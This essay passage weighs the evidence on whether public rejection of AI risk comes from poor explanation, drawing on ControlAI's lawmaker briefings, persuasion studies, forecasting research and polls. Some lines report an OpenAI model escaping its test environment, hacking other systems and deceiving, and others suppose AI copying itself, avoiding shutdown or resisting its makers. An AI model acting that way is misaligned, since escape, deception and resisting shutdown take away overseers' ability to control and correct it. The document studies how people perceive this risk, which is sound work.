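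When a lawmaker says that a catastrophe won't happen, García Martínez asks what belief lies behind the objection. One lawmaker thought a company's board would stop its AI if it posed an unacceptable risk. Explaining neural networks would not have addressed this assumption, because it was about companies. García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always work perfectly. The question is slightly unfair, since a board could stop most disasters without being perfect, but it gets both people discussing the assumption behind the objection.

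Finally, ControlAI gives lawmakers lines they can repeat. A lawmaker who supports the campaign has to explain why to colleagues and voters, and will quickly forget a pitch full of technical detail. One line is "AI is grown, not built", meaning that developers train AI rather than program it line by line. It is short and roughly true, but it doesn't explain why AI would be dangerous, since harmless things like yeast are also grown. Miles's viewers would get the missing steps, but a lawmaker with only 45 minutes may remember just the slogan.

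### The word "extinction"

ControlAI asked the lawmakers it met to support a short public statement. It says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It also praises specialized AI for science and medicine, warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. One in three of the first group of lawmakers backed it.

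In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2026) reported that she had given 140 introductory briefings by February 2026, 14 of them to staff alone, and that the campaign had over 100 supporters. When ControlAI first showed the statement to several staffers and MPs, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", and García Martínez sometimes believed them.

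These advisers knew Parliament well, but they misjudged what lawmakers would accept. That differs from the curse of knowledge, which is misjudging what an audience knows or can understand. Explainers who worry about sounding strange can make the same mistake as the advisers and weaken a claim that people would have tolerated. García Martínez concluded that a campaigner should require much more negative feedback before abandoning a core message than before changing a minor point. The rule worked for her, but it could lead a campaigner with a hopeless message to waste years.

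The signatures are weaker evidence that lawmakers understood the argument. All these figures come from the campaign, which had no comparison group, such as lawmakers who received only the list of names or only the explanation. The lawmakers also chose to take a meeting, and García Martínez at first looked for lawmakers already interested in AI. A lawmaker can agree with the statement's first sentence, which is about what experts have said, without knowing why the experts are worried.

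García Martínez writes that the first supporters were the hardest to win, and that growth sped up after 40 or 50 had signed. Supporters helped by introducing their colleagues, and more voters wrote to their MPs using ControlAI's email tool. One in three of the first 70 or so lawmakers briefed had signed, which is about 23 supporters. Between May 2025 and February 2026, the campaign gained more than 75 others, while García Martínez gave only about 55 further briefings to lawmakers. Some of the new supporters may have had an earlier briefing or met one of her colleagues, but the briefings she gave in those months can't account for all of them. Dividing 100 supporters by 140 briefings therefore doesn't give a success rate.

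Some lawmakers have gone beyond signing and argued the case in public. In December 2025, MPs used debates and newspaper articles to call for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the House of Lords discussed the threat twice the following month. A politician who argues for a policy in public probably understands the case better than one who has only signed, though they could also be repeating a briefing. García Martínez wants supporters to be able to explain the problem in their own words. ControlAI could ask a sample of them to do so a few months after their briefings, but she doesn't report that it has tried.

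## Do clearer explanations change people's minds?

If outsiders reject AI risk because nobody has explained it in terms they can follow, a good explanation would make them more worried. People who already know the arguments would also worry more than people who don't, and hardly anyone who understands the case well would reject it. Researchers have some evidence on each prediction, mostly from small studies.

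### Experts who don't know the terms

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who worked in AI or had studied machine learning at graduate level. 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, while 21% knew it at least "a fair amount". The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.

Some of this unfamiliarity is ordinary specialization. About four in ten were just as unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization and Markov random fields, both topics from machine learning courses. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Just over half agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what "instrumental convergence" refers to.

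Less familiar respondents worried less. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" well (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggested that skepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

The correlation can't establish that reading the literature changes people's minds. The sample included about ten AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the survey. They know the terms because of their work, and they disagreed far more strongly than academics did with the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks. In a sample this small, a few such people can produce a correlation even if reading never changed anyone's mind. People may also read about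 AI because they are already worried about it. The correlation was also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

Field also ran an experiment, which is better suited to showing cause. Each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but by too little to rule out chance, and the warnings did not clearly raise it more than the WIRED article did. Only 87 people reached this part of the study, about 22 per text, so the experiment would probably have missed anything short of a large effect.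 It also tested reactions to warnings by well-known writers, not the effect of teaching the concepts that respondents lacked.

### One short argument

AI Impacts' 2024 poll *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* asked Americans for their P(doom), showed them one short argument, and asked again. About 570 people took part over four rounds. In the main round of 500, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. If the people who changed their answers had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this uneven would occur roughly 6 or 7% of the time, so the arguments may have had almost no effect.

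One of the eleven arguments was a control. It had the same introduction as the others, about how AI might threaten humanity, but argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling. AI Impacts took this as a reason to doubt that the public can tell a real argument from noise. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* objected that the control is a good argument about music, and that participants may have rated it as one. The control ranked third from last by change in P(doom), which gives this objection some support.

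The poll is also a poor test of clear explanation because it used compressed summaries like the four-line argument, which anyone who believes the curse-of-knowledge diagnosis would have expected to fail. But in the first round, which gave more information by listing counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. A full explanation of a disputed subject has to include the objections, so understanding the subject better may well make a reader less worried.

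The argument from expert opinion did worst of all. The poll's version mentioned that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on extinction, but the median participant had started at 11%. As one commenter pointed out, this may have pulled answers down toward 5%. Participants who started above 5% and trusted the experts completely would have lowered their estimates, which the poll would have recorded as a failure to persuade. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against ControlAI's habit of opening a briefing with a list of famous names.

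ControlAI's list includes no percentage, and García Martínez counts signatures rather than changes in probability estimates. A list could get lawmakers to listen without changing anyone's P(doom).

How persuasive an explanation appears depends heavily on how researchers measure it. In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, an EA Forum post, 79% of participants reported being more concerned about catastrophic risks after spending an average of three minutes with educational material. But asking people whether something has increased their concern is close to a leading question. AI Impacts instead compared people's estimates from before and after, and most had not changed.

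### Longer explanations

Two studies from 2026 gave people more time. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what readers think of it, and found little or no difference. To check that reading could change views at all, the researchers also gave 100 Americans excerpts from three articles about the dangers of AI and analyzed responses from the 97 who passed a comprehension test. These readers came to see AI's effect on society as more negative and to trust safety testing less. The evidence for the first change was overwhelming. The result was inconclusive for views on whether humans might lose control of AI, the central claim of AI risk.

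So people who had read and understood the articles became gloomier about AI in general but did not clearly accept the specific argument. This may be partly because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about loss of control before and after the reading.

The most encouraging result for explainers comes from a Harvard book event in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who filled in a survey both before and after. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before the event,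 nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

This is roughly what the diagnosis predicts, but the event had no control group, and one of the researchers evaluating the talk had also given it. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its median estimate beforehand was already around 50%. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous survey.

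Before the talk, newcomers gave about the same estimates as people who knew the subject well, but afterwards the newcomers tended to give higher ones. This fits the diagnosis badly, because if the talk had simply supplied background that newcomers lacked, they should have ended up close to the people who already had it.

### Eight weeks of argument

The strongest evidence against the diagnosis comes from a study of people who had plenty of time to understand each other. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were skeptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025.

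The skeptics read introductory material on AI risk, questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere, and spent a median of 80 hours each on the project, compared with 31 for the concerned group. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarize each other's views. By the end, the skeptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and three of the six people who lowered their estimates attributed this to governments and the public taking the risk more seriously. Arguments made during the project seem to have had little effect.

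At the end, everyone listed the best three arguments for each side. The skeptics' list for the concerned side included instrumental convergence, the difficulty of alignment and the commercial pressure to be careless, and the concerned group had listed all three too. One skeptic wrote that the skeptics had given "no convincing argument" for dismissing instrumental convergence. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that misunderstanding was unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement.

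They called this moderate evidence, which seems right, because they judged the similarity of the lists themselves and a person can list an argument's main points without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. Some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. The researchers allowed that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

The two groups' disagreements are more informative than their medians. Both thought that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The skeptics expected the world to change slowly, thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. That distrust is a problem for anyone trying to close an inferential distance, because a listener can understand a six-step argument perfectly and still doubt its conclusion. If they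 think each step is 80% likely, given the ones before it, they will put the conclusion at about 26%. The concerned side replied that survival also requires many things to go right. More explanation won't settle whether survival or extinction has more requirements. The skeptics said they would change their minds if they saw real AI systems doing dangerous things, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown.

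The definition of catastrophe also widened the gap. It covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a future in which AI permanently ruled billions of living people would not have counted. When the researchers asked about a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the median estimate was 30% among the skeptics and 40% among the concerned.

Defenders of the diagnosis can reply that these skeptics were skilled forecasters, not members of the public. The researchers had picked them from an earlier tournament because they put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and defended that estimate well. This excluded anyone the tournament's arguments had already persuaded. The project therefore shows that informed people can reject AI risk, but it doesn't show how many ordinary skeptics would still reject it after 80 hours of study, and few of them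 will ever study it for that long.

### Death, trust and confidence

Other people who want the public to take AI risk seriously think that understanding was never the main problem. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid thinking about death, become defensive when reminded of it, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. On this view, people in AI safety are unusual because they can hear that everyone might die and act on it, and they wrongly expect others to do the same. Like the curse of knowledge, this is a misjudgment of the audience, but it concerns what listeners can bear to hear rather than what they know.

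Their evidence for these causes comes from research on other subjects. In their own experiment, in October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four short messages and asked which in each set was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about existential risk did worst overall, but ranked fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

The results fit the personal-relevance explanation better than the one about death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring mass death to mind, but they did better than messages about existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute much of the children theme's strength to news stories about teenagers' suicides. A forced choice only ranks messages against each other, so a message can lose to one about jobs and still persuade people. One-line messages also have no room for an explanation,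 so the test can't show how well a clear explanation would have done.

Climate campaigners have long paid attention to people's values and whom they trust. The British charity Climate Outreach groups the public by values, finds out which messengers each group believes, and trains those messengers to speak. Some recent American results suggest that values and trust matter for AI too. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with this worry has risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. It is hard to see why explanations would have become clearer only for liberals.

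Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest the same thing. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), warnings from the heads of AI companies convinced liberals but not conservatives. The researchers then tried a real incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. They recommended starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing that incident, and only then discussing catastrophe. They also found that people could support safety rules without worrying about catastrophe. The groups were small, but a real incident helps an explainer because listeners who have heard about it don't need to follow an argument that such a thing could happen.

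In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a 2025 post on MIRI's website, Soares argues that listeners take social cues from the speaker's manner. He says they will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats the threat as obvious and serious.

This is in tension with Yudkowsky's advice not to show more confidence than the argument has so far justified. A speaker can follow both by being open about what they believe without acting as though it should already be obvious to the listener. ControlAI's success with the word "extinction" fits Soares's view, but the campaign also gave a careful explanation, so we can't tell how much each contributed. An experiment could isolate the effect of confidence by having the same speaker give the same talk once confidently and once apologetically.

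### Concern without an explanation

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans no longer rejected AI risk, although all of these diagnoses are meant to explain why the public rejects it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Earlier that month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

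The Quinnipiac University Poll followed a run of news about rogue AI agents, and the news probably did more than any explanation to make people concerned. People can also be concerned without understanding the argument. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Someone who fully understands the risk from autonomous agents could reasonably still worry more about human misuse, but many people have probably never heard why an AI might resist its makers. The same poll found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, whose names help ControlAI get British lawmakers to listen.

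### When "you haven't understood" is unfair

People who disagree with a claim are often told that they haven't understood it. This is hard to answer, because if they study the subject and still disagree, they can be told they haven't studied it enough. After the earlier forecasting tournament, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never really met the arguments before, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was too little even for a smart person. That was a reasonable guess, and the 2023 project tested it. Anyone who thinks 80 hours was also too little should say how many would be enough.

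The charge applies equally to the AI experts. Some readers of the tournament results suspected that the experts had spent too much time with people who shared their views and had never properly understood the skeptics.

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* looked at the reasons given by Americans who disagreed with the 2023 extinction statement. The most common, at 36%, was that other problems matter more. Another 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and only 8.8% said that AI would stay under human control. Miles's stop-button story directly addresses the last group's objection, but it is less obvious what an explainer should say to people who think other problems matter more. Some of them may be ranking problems by how soon they will arrive, which a person can do while fully understanding the argument.

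Researchers can test the diagnosis by measuring understanding separately from agreement. They could randomly give newcomers a plain explanation, a typical expert's explanation or an unrelated text, then ask them to restate the argument. People who believe the argument would grade the answers without knowing who wrote them or whether the writer agreed. It would be strong evidence against the diagnosis if the plain version produced much better summaries but no more concern, or if people who rejected the argument summarized it as well as those who accepted it. Hou and colleagues' study had part of this design, but it used its comprehension test only to exclude people, and just 3 of the 100 who read about AI's dangers failed it.
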